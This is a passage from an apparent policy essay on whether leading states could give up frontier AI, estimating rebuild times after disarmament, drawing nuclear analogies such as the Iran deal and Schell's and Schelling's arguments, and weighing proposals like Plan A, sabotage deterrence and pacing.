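This undermines the second step of their argument. They divided knowledge into explicit knowledge, which people can copy by impersonal means, and tacit knowledge, which they cannot. Skill in a model's weights fits neither category, because nobody can read it there but anyone can copy the file. The copy does not need practice or teaching to preserve the skill, and after fifty years in storage it would work as well as on the first day if someone had a computer to run it.

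It is harder to say how much research skill current models have, because the main figures come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its own models made the ratings. It had said earlier that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

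One outside test points to the same limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This small sample suggests that models have acquired much of the practical skill that took Los Alamos 3,000 people, but less of the judgement that the weapons designers described as an art. Models may soon acquire that judgement too, given how quickly the companies say the share is rising.

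If a state tried to give up its knowledge, a model that could do research would preserve that knowledge as a retired weapons designer does, but the model would never die and could work in many places at once. The knowledge would be lost only if every copy were destroyed, and nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett adds that such models could rapidly improve training methods simply by running, without any large training run for inspectors to detect. Limits on human researchers would then be far less effective. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore aims to stop development before AI can automate the research, and its limits on people would be weak protection if the agreement came too late.

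### Secrecy, bans and jobs

Governments have four main ways to restrict knowledge, and each works better on knowledge that does not exist yet than on existing knowledge. Barnett classes continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. But he expects governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

**Secrecy law.** The strictest model is the US Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government eventually failed, and the case drew attention to the article and confirmed some of its guesses. A student working for a civil liberties group then found a detailed report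 on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

Secrecy can slow the spread of a new method, perhaps by a few months if the reasoning models are a guide. But a leading state that keeps a method secret still has the knowledge, so it has not disarmed, and its lead over other states grows. Secrecy would also make it harder for inspectors to tell whether a laboratory had stopped its research or only stopped publishing.

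**Bans on research** would apply to the state's own researchers as well. The treaty text published by If Anyone Builds It would have each government set up an agency to explain to scientists what the ban covers and to punish violations in proportion to their seriousness. It would also provide a secure channel for people to report forbidden methods they discover by accident, so that the agency could contain them. This is sensible, because a researcher trying to make a medical model cheaper could easily find a technique that makes every model cheaper.

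Even an imperfect ban would help a limit on training compute last longer. But it would be hard to tell whether a ban was having this effect, because the main evidence of a violation would be an unpublished method.

The same text, like the MIRI draft, would have inspectors interview and keep track of researchers. Barnett warns that researchers may move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that a government that will not open its military data centres will probably not open its classified research programmes either. A state with no such programme would also have trouble proving that it had none. Inspectors interviewing a scientist in an authoritarian country would also have to consider whether someone had influenced the scientist's answers beforehand.

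After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, paid many of them to do civilian research instead. A similar programme for AI researchers could be quite cheap. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, half of Belfield's lowest estimate for the cost of a single frontier training run in about 2030.

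Paying researchers to change jobs treats them better than tracking them, but it makes them less likely to forget what they know. A researcher who moves to medical AI stays in practice, and one who moves to an unrelated field will probably want much more than money. Governments would have to choose between keeping researchers content and letting their skills fade. For the first few years, keeping them content seems more important, because their skills would barely fade in that time anyway and an unhappy expert can leave the country.

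### The cost to scientific freedom

A ban on research into general-purpose AI would reach much further than bomb secrecy did. Nuclear weapons design was a small field, and most of the people in it worked for governments and had agreed to keep secrets. AI research is spread across universities and companies, and shares its mathematics with statistics, language research and much of modern biology. Cautious scientists would probably avoid harmless questions that were close to the banned ones. A ban on methods that cut the cost of training would also hurt hospitals and poor countries that could have used them to build their own models.

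Free speech law would be another obstacle in the United States. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The ruling does not make every restriction unlawful, but a ban on publishing training code would end up in court, where the government would have to show how particular code could lead to a catastrophe.

The plans to monitor people raise a different problem, because someone could lose privacy for what they know rather than for anything they have done. If Anyone Builds It suggests that states might go further and extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the present course. A government that already watches its scientists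 could use a list of the most capable ones, with their addresses, for other purposes.

These drawbacks would be easier to justify if the controls were narrow and caused a long delay. Limits on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training come closest to this, since a few specialised teams do much of the work on them and delaying it keeps every other control effective for longer. Monitoring thousands of people around the world would restrict liberty far more, and would be least effective against a government running the forbidden research itself. If AI systems come to do most of the research, neither approach will be enough, and governments would have to monitor the chips that run those systems instead of the researchers.

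## How fast a state could rebuild what it gave up

A state that gives up frontier AI will still know how to build AI models for years afterwards, so the benefit to other states depends on how long it would take to rebuild. If rebuilding would take ten years, other states would have time to notice a violation and respond.

To rebuild, the state needs chips, code and people who can use them, and then it has to carry out a training run. It can look for chips and staff at the same time, so only the slower search counts, but it cannot start training until it has both:

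rebuild time = the longer of (time to obtain chips, time to recover code and staff) + training run

American intelligence agencies reasoned in much the same way about Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran needing at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The agencies thought the rest of the work on the bomb would also take a year. They assumed Iran could do both at once, so they estimated about one year in total.

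### The length of the training run

The training run is the easiest part to calculate:

training run in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per chip per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually well below 100 per cent, because chips wait for data from one another and stop when something breaks.

Suppose a state wants to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and has 100,000 chips. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would take

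5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

The 40 per cent is an assumption. Scher and colleagues use 50 per cent when they estimate training costs, which would shorten the run to 116 days. The number of chips matters more. A million chips would need only about two weeks if they could all work on one model.

The calculation leaves out failed runs and the experiments that companies do before a large training run. A state repeating its own earlier work would need fewer of both, since its staff would already know which settings had worked.

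### Four ways to disarm

The table applies the formula to four cases, using the 145-day run. The last column is for a state that waits two years before it starts to rebuild, while researchers elsewhere keep cutting the required compute by two-thirds each year.

| What the state did | Time to obtain chips | Time to recover code and staff | Rebuild time | Rebuild time after two years of progress elsewhere |
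|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a hidden copy of the weights | None | None | Hours, with no training run | Hours, but the model is out of date |
| Deleted the weights, kept chips and staff | None | None | About 5 months | About 16 days |
| Dispersed the staff as well | None | 6 to 18 months | About 11 to 23 months | About 6½ to 18½ months |
| Decommissioned its chips, with chip plants closed too | A decade or more | Overlaps with the search for chips | A decade or more | Much less if some chips remain |

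An owner cannot prove that no copy of a finished model survives, so a cautious rival would have to plan for the first case even if the state had done everything in the second or third row.

The five-month figure in the second row is probably too high for the United States, which has far more than 100,000 chips. It could also start from a downloadable open model and skip part of the training.

Nobody has tried what the third row describes, so the figure of six to eighteen months is a guess. The best guide to the upper end is an estimate by Scher and colleagues, who expect that if the United States and China both stopped and nobody stopped the rest of the world, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. That developer would have fewer chips than a superpower that had dispersed its researchers, but it would have a working team. At the lower end, researchers who had moved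 to other jobs would still remember the methods, and a government could call them back in an emergency. Finding them, rebuilding the software and getting a large cluster to run reliably would still take months. Models that write code would speed this up, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

The decade in the last row also comes from Scher and colleagues, who say rebuilding the necessary infrastructure "might" take that long if governments decommissioned both existing chips and the supply chain that makes new ones. They give no calculation, but the order of magnitude is plausible. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature, although a country restoring a process that had already worked should be much faster.

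Closing the chip factories matters most to how long rebuilding would take. 100,000 H100s would cost around $3 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, which any leading state could afford. Factories that needed two years to replace the roughly 20 million leading AI chips now in the world would make 100,000 in less than four days. A state that scrapped its chips while the factories kept running would therefore need months, rather than a decade, to have replacements delivered and installed. The United States could not produce the fourth case alone, because it depends on factories in other countries.

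### Progress made elsewhere

The training run gets shorter every year if researchers anywhere keep improving the methods and publishing them. At the historical three-fold rate, the 145-day run would take 48 days after one year, 16 after two and about 5 after three. Barnett reports estimates of progress as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the run would take about two and a half days after one year.

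Published methods would also shorten the time needed to rebuild a staff, but this effect is harder to quantify, so the staff estimate in the table is unchanged.

Algorithmic progress would shorten the ten-year estimate in the fourth case most. If algorithms improved threefold each year, after ten years the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000. Training a model as capable as Grok 4 would then take roughly 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft treaty starts to require approval. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could do it in about 15 days. The state could therefore recover its old capability with a cabinet of surviving chips, without rebuilding its chip plants.

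It would not even have to wait ten years. Suppose that a state scrapped nearly everything but hid 1,000 chips. If it started the Grok 4-sized run at once, it would need about 40 years. If it waited for better methods, the total would be

t + 40 ÷ 3ᵗ years

where t is the number of years before it starts. The total is smallest when t is about 3.4. The run then takes about 11 months, and the state has its old capability back after roughly 4.3 years.

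These figures assume that research elsewhere continues at its old pace. If every country closed its chip plants, researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and progress would probably slow. The figures also measure only the time a state needs to regain its old level. If other states had kept training larger models, the disarmed state would reach that level quickly and still be behind. But if every state had stopped at the same level, the first to regain it would lead.

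### The year sought in the Iran deal

The clearest attempt to set a rebuild time by international agreement is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with the United States and five other powers in 2015. Iran had no weapons to give up, so negotiators used its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. The Arms Control Association (2024) put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and about twelve months under it.

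The longer time came from limits on the number of Iran's enrichment machines and on its stock of uranium. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the machines enrich, at no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235. A bomb normally uses about 90 per cent. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council at the time, as saying that the year was meant to give other governments long enough "to generate an international response". Baruch had estimated in 1946 that a state seizing one of the international plants would also need about a year.

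If the rest of the work on a bomb already took a year, slowing Iran's enrichment from a few months to twelve may not have changed the total time, which depends on the longer task. It did lengthen the part that inspectors could observe, because they were watching the declared enrichment plants, while work on detonators can be done in a workshop that nobody knows about. If Iran had finished the workshop part in secret beforehand, the year of enrichment would have been the only warning left. An agreement on AI would have the same reason to lengthen the visible step, the large training run on declared chips, because a small team can prepare code and data almost anywhere.

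By the same formula, for a Grok 4-sized run to take a full year, a state could have only about 40,000 chips of the kind described above free for training, or around 0.2 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. Inspectors would have to make sure that every other chip in the country was busy with permitted work or switched off. At the historical rate of progress, the limit would fall to about 13,000 chips the next year and 4,400 the year after.

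Iran's case also shows that a state can rebuild faster as its knowledge grows. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Iran had installed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges and might have needed only a few months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put that time at "probably less than one week". State Department officials thought that returning to the original limits would lengthen it again, but no longer to a full year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better machines. Better training methods would weaken a limit on chips in the same way, but the engineers who develop them could be in another country.

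Destroying Iran's plants seems to have added only about half a year to the time it would need to build a complete bomb. Before the strikes of June 2025, the American estimate was three to six months, and since then it has been nine to twelve, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Iran's enriched uranium was still in the country, and its foreign minister said it was under the rubble.

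Breakout time assumes that a state would cheat in its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones, and concludes that the measure does not accurately describe Iran's ability to build a weapon. A State Department official called it a useful way to structure the talks and sell the result politically. The 40,000-chip limit would have the same uses and the same weakness, since inspectors could not count chips they had never found.

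### Schell's weaponless deterrence

A short rebuild time looks like a defect in any disarmament plan. The American writer Jonathan Schell, who campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, argued in his 1984 book *The Abolition* that it could be what makes disarmament safe. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, sets out the argument. Schell wanted a way to abolish nuclear weapons without first creating a world government, which hardly anyone seemed to want. His reasoning went roughly like this:

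1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons.
2. If one state broke the treaty and rearmed, the states it threatened would therefore rearm too.
3. The violator would soon be back in the old balance of terror, having gained nothing.
4. Knowing this, it would not start.

In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". The treaty would let states prepare to rearm and would regulate how ready each could be. Later, the defence analyst Michael Mazarr described states that could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks, and two RAND analysts imagined the major powers rebuilding hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months.

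Schell still held the core of this view in *The Power of Abolition*, his reply to a study by George Perkovich and James Acton of the obstacles to disarmament. He thought that if a great power such as Russia broke the treaty, the only thing other countries could do to stop it was return to nuclear arms themselves. But he did not want the world to remain permanently ready to rearm. He proposed further steps "below zero" after the last weapon was gone, ending with a law that made possession a crime against humanity.

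*Required Reading for Assuring the Future*, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's review of one of his later books, quotes his view that the surviving know-how would be "as much a source of reassurance" as a danger. Some supporters of disarmament disagree. Ford cites Harald Müller, who objects that permanent readiness to rebuild would preserve both the organisations with the strongest interest in preventing final abolition and the belief that nuclear war could come at any time.

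### Schelling's nervous world

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, began from the same fact as Schell but reached the opposite conclusion. In 1976 he asked what it means to say that a country has the bomb. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) answers that it is more useful to give a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to make its first two, while India, having already built some, might need a few weeks. On this view, disarmament delays every state's schedule but does not eliminate it.

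He thought that governments would keep their rearmament schedules short. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer, so inspectors would be unlikely to find it all, and each responsible government would have to assume that the others had hidden some. If a serious war broke out or seemed likely, every former nuclear power would hurry to rearm before its enemies did. The first to succeed could bomb the others' laboratories and stores, or threaten to do so unless they gave up. He noted that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and that governments invented and used them before the war ended.

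Schelling concluded that a dozen or so countries would keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild and prepared lists of one another's facilities to attack. He called this "a nervous world." He supported large reductions but did not want to trade the existing calm for a possible race. He allowed for one better outcome, in which the rivals agreed to rearm together to small arsenals under the inspections already in place.

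Herman Kahn wrote in 1960 that a few hidden bombs would matter little if states had large arsenals but a great deal if they had disarmed, although he thought the ability to rearm could discourage cheating. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, argued that only finished weapons can deter, not the factories that make them. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* adds that a state that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start sooner in a crisis.

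Defenders of Schell's idea have two main replies, and Ford finds neither convincing. Mazarr thought governments would be very unlikely to plan on firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford answers that, unless the slower side's plants could survive an attack, the faster side would have a strong motive to strike regardless of its earlier plans. Bruce Blair, who favoured taking nuclear forces off alert, thought that the first few weapons back in service would make the rest of the race more stable. He thus seems to concede that having some ready weapons is more stable than having none. Schelling may still have been too pessimistic. In the 1990s analysts thought that as many as 40 countries were technically able to build nuclear weapons, and most of them have never raced to do it. But many of those countries rely on American protection, which the United States could not offer in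 the same form in a world without nuclear weapons.

### The two arguments applied to AI

Schell's reasoning assumes that the victims of a violation can respond before the violator has gained much, which would not hold if the violator had hidden a copy of its weights. The violator could run its old model within hours, while a rival that had deleted its weights would need about 145 days to retrain its model, plus however long it took to discover the cheating. With the same 100,000 chips, the violator could complete another full training run in those 145 days, so it would have a new model at about the time its rival had recreated the old one.

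The cheating state's lead could also grow by itself if its model was good at AI research. Over 145 days, training methods improving at the historical rate would become about 1.5 times as efficient. If the model sped up improvement to 60-fold a year, they would become five times as efficient, and the state's next training run would achieve as much as a rival's run on five times as many chips.

It is uncertain whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. So far, leads have not kept growing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government would also have to find a way to use a finished model, for example in cyberattacks or weapons design, whereas a single nuclear bomb can threaten a city immediately. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, the past few years will be a poor guide to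 how leads develop.

Schelling's race fits AI rather well, because the two leading states would rebuild at very different speeds. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. If it used 500,000 chips for a training run and China used 100,000 for the same run, the Americans would finish in 29 days and the Chinese in 145. China would have to start about four months earlier to finish at the same time, and would feel pressure to do so at the first sign of trouble. American officials would know this and might start early too. Either state would start by moving chips from serving customers to training, which its rivals might not notice without inspectors inside the data centres. If they did notice, large data centres would be easy targets for sabotage.

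One way to reduce both dangers would be to let each leading state keep a sealed, encrypted copy of its last model, with foreign inspectors checking the seals. If one state opened its copy, or somebody found a hidden copy running, the others could open theirs the same day. Nobody would gain much from hiding a copy, because everyone would already have a legal one. This is close to what Schell proposed, and it would probably make an agreement more stable. But every state could then rebuild within hours, so it would be hard to say that any of them had given up the capability.

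In Schell's proposal, the threat that everyone would rearm deters violations, because rearmament would leave the violator no better off. This kind of deterrence does not help against one of the main reasons for wanting AI disarmament, the fear of a system that no government could control. If one state began to build such a system, a second state that built its own in reply would add to the danger. Scher and colleagues share this fear, so their draft relies on finding violations early and then on sanctions, and it leaves states free to go further and disrupt the project themselves.

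The fourth case in the table comes closest to allowing time for that kind of response. A state with no chip plants would need years of conspicuous construction to return to the frontier, so its rivals could object, bargain or intervene before it had anything to use. They would have no reason to race in the first week of a crisis, but they would still have to look for a hidden copy of a model and the few chips needed to run it.

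## Why leading states might refuse, and what is proposed instead

Even if inspectors could check every step, a leading state might decide that it would lose more than it gained by giving up frontier AI. As of late September 2026, no government appears to have offered to give up frontier AI it already has, although several have called for limits on what companies build next.

### What governments have said

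At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a release from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

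Some legislators want to go further. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The bill would also require the United Kingdom to work for an international ban, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti is not a neutral source, since he runs ControlAI, which promotes the British bill and has circulated its own draft in Congress. That draft would let companies keep developing other AI for defence and economic competition.

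These bills would ban something nobody has built yet, and would apparently leave today's models, chips and laboratories alone. They resemble the non-nuclear states' promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons more than the nuclear-weapon states' promise to negotiate disarmament.

### The decision as an inequality

Giving up frontier AI pays for a leading state if

ΔP × C > q × L + B

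- ΔP is the fall in the chance of a catastrophe that would hit every country, such as humans losing control of an AI system.
- C is what that catastrophe would cost the state.
- q is the chance that a rival cheats and nobody finds out in time.
- L is the cost of falling behind that rival.
- B is the value of the benefits the state gives up, such as economic growth.

As an illustration, suppose a state measures losses on a scale where 100 means losing everything it values. It thinks an agreement would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and carry a 10 per cent chance of undetected cheating, and it sets L at 30 and B at 1.5. The expected gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the expected loss is 0.10 × 30 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the state would narrowly accept. The table changes these figures one belief at a time.

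| What the state believes | Gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting figures | 5 | 4.5 | Accept, narrowly |
| The agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 1 point | 1 | 4.5 | Refuse |
| The agreement cuts it by 10 points | 10 | 4.5 | Accept |
| The chance of undetected cheating is 40 per cent | 5 | 13.5 | Refuse |
| Falling behind is as bad as the catastrophe (L = 100) | 5 | 11.5 | Refuse |
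| Falling behind matters much less (L = 10) | 5 | 2.5 | Accept |
| AI's benefits are worth four times as much (B = 6) | 5 | 9 | Refuse |
| It would halt alone, cutting the risk by half a point while its rival overtakes it | 0.5 | 31.5 | Refuse |

A cheating rival would also bring back some of the danger. If all of the danger returned, the gain in the first row would shrink to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, equal to the cost.

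The formula also leaves out the chance, r, that a rival overtakes the state without an agreement. Including it makes the expected loss from agreeing (q − r) × L + B. For a leader that puts r at 5 per cent, the loss drops from 4.5 to 3. For a country in second place that puts r at 60 per cent, it drops to −13.5, so that country would gain from the agreement even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. But the leader would also have to count its hope of winning among the benefits it gave up, which could easily push its expected loss back above 5.

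This may be why proposals for a deal often expect the US to be more reluctant than China. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to one such proposal, argues that an enforced tie would favour China because China is losing the race.

### Which terms people dispute

Supporters of a halt mostly argue about ΔP. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But ΔP in the inequality is the reduction in risk that an agreement would bring, which is smaller than the total risk if other countries can still build the dangerous system.

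The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that something hard to imagine, as viruses once were, is not necessarily improbable.

There is similar disagreement about L. Fearon thinks that ordinary countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from disarming a nuclear power, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, falling behind is less harmful than governments fear, and an agreement is easier to accept. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose own proposal relies on sabotage, warn that officials at the other extreme might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan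 "Better dead than Red". A state with that attitude, represented by the row with L = 100, would need the agreement to cut the risk by more than 11.5 points.

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American technological lead. Inspections might also leak sensitive information, even if every state complied.

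### Halting alone

The strongest practical argument for refusing is that a country can't remove the danger by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

In Gan's model, a leader with the same six-month lead could pause for about 12 months, because the follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less and less to copy once the leader stops. However, he took the 12 months from another group's scenario and inferred the amount of copying from it, so his figure is not independent evidence against the shorter estimate. The model also shows that a leader that normally spent half its computing power on making AI more capable could cut that share to just under 1 per cent and keep its lead, but at 0.5 per cent the follower would pass it after about 20 months.

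Many Americans who want to stay ahead say they would use the lead for safety. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it to make AI safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. His plan depends on the leading government choosing to slow down. *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that the winner will have little lead and will not use it that way.

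### Dangers to the winner

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence. A country might lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of what it had built. Safety work takes time, so a competitor that skips it may finish first and still be in danger from its own AI.

War could start in several ways. Racing states might hand more of their nuclear decisions to machines, and secret cyberattacks could leave one side overestimating its own strength in a crisis. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack before that happened. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would launch such a preemptive attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would lightly attack a nuclear-armed country. But they think a government might take the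 risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could lower the danger of such an attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. This matters even if AI can't overturn the balance of power, because a rival may attack if it believes that AI can. Such restraint leaves the capability in place and depends on rivals believing that American intentions won't change.

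Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and say that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race comes from the American technology industry. If they are right, American efforts to win could prompt China to start competing. However, public behaviour is limited evidence about a secretive government.

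### Ukraine's warheads

People who oppose giving up weapons often point to Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, roughly 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, along with many shorter-range ones. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

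Ukraine never had operational control of the warheads, so it gave up the chance of building a deterrent rather than a working one. This weakens the usual lesson that a state should never exchange a weapon for a promise. Moscow controlled the codes and the chain of command, and Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain the weapons. Ukraine had skilled missile engineers and might have taken control in time, but this would probably have led to isolation and perhaps an earlier conflict with Russia.

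A leading AI state would give up more than Ukraine did, because it can already run its models. But the Ukrainian deal was unusually one-sided, since Ukraine handed its weapons to a neighbour that kept its own. Under an AI agreement, both leading states would give something up and inspect each other. The United States and China would also keep their nuclear weapons, so neither would be as exposed as Ukraine was. Ukraine is a better warning for a smaller country deciding whether to rely on a promise of protection or of access to someone else's AI.

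### How much checking is enough

Gan's model gives a surprisingly low answer. He assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both are back in the race. With *p* as the chance of being caught, honesty pays when

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

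which gives p ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Inspectors would therefore not need to catch every cheat, only enough to make cheating a poor gamble. A rival that did cheat would still succeed about two times in three, which is little comfort if the fear is an AI system that nobody can control. To cut that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the monitoring would have to be about six times as intense. In Gan's example that is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

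The payoffs are Gan's assumptions, and he says no evidence guides the values behind them. His more useful result is that the cost of deterring cheating rises over time, because growing stocks of chips leave inspectors less time to detect it. In his main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out any agreement. Gan counts only the money spent on inspections, so the security risk of letting a rival into one's data centres would make agreement harder still.

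### Plan A: let others catch up

Plan A tries to make a deal attractive by keeping most of AI's benefits. The AI Futures Project presents it as a scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They later raise a shared limit on capability in step with each other, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Several things would change for the leading states:

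- Companies would publish their research, including how they train frontier models. Data centres that only serve customers could stay private.
- Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier.
- Each side would know where the other's chips were and could send auditors to the data centres.
- If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the computing power that the other had added since it began, for example with remote switches. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

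Each country would still regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox on the Effective Altruism Forum. They report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

The leading states would give up their secrecy and their lead, but their capability would keep growing, so the plan would close the gap between states without disarming anyone. It resembles the 1946 idea of spreading atomic plants among countries, except that private companies would own the plants. In the inequality, auditing lowers q, a shared frontier lowers L, and continued growth keeps B small.

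Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons against a permanent stop. Agreements break down, as New START and the Iran deal did. The longer a stop lasts, the more damage hidden chips can do. Better methods eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary laboratory equipment. And a long delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics, that AI might help prevent.

By the plan's estimates, inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million to remain untraced. A secret project with a million chips could presumably move faster. Publishing everything makes the declared programmes easier to trust, but secret projects could use the published research too.

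*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that Plan A explains in detail how the two states would watch and threaten each other but has almost no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to agree each time on how much to raise the limit, and either could stall. Gan's model also suggests that a five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating or other extra terms. Slower growth in the number of chips would help too.

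### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states should rely on the threat of sabotage instead of an agreement. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project. They might covertly spoil a training run, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it. Because every state would expect this response, none would make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes the situation among the leading states.

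This would suit a leading state that refused to disarm, because it could keep its models, its companies and the benefits of both. This would also limit the harm of falling behind, since the state in second place could stop the first from using its lead.

However, deterrence through sabotage depends on detecting the target, so hidden data centres and disguised training runs would weaken it just as they weaken inspections. Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that many people still considered harmless. Governments would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a bid for dominance, or one side might attack over something the other regarded as routine.

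Sabotage and disarmament can be combined. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed, and Plan A would build the means of destruction into the agreement.

### Pacing and shared safety research

Several company leaders would rather slow AI development than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the idea. Miotti objects that slowing down would still lead to superintelligence, only later.

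Pacing is not disarmament, because national programmes and their weights would stay in place, but it may be easier to agree on. If both leading states slowed by the same amount, neither would have to give up its position, and they could use the extra time for safety research. If only one slowed, global risk could rise. In Gan's model, some domestic speed limits raise it while lowering the leader's own risk, because they slow the leader just when a racing follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

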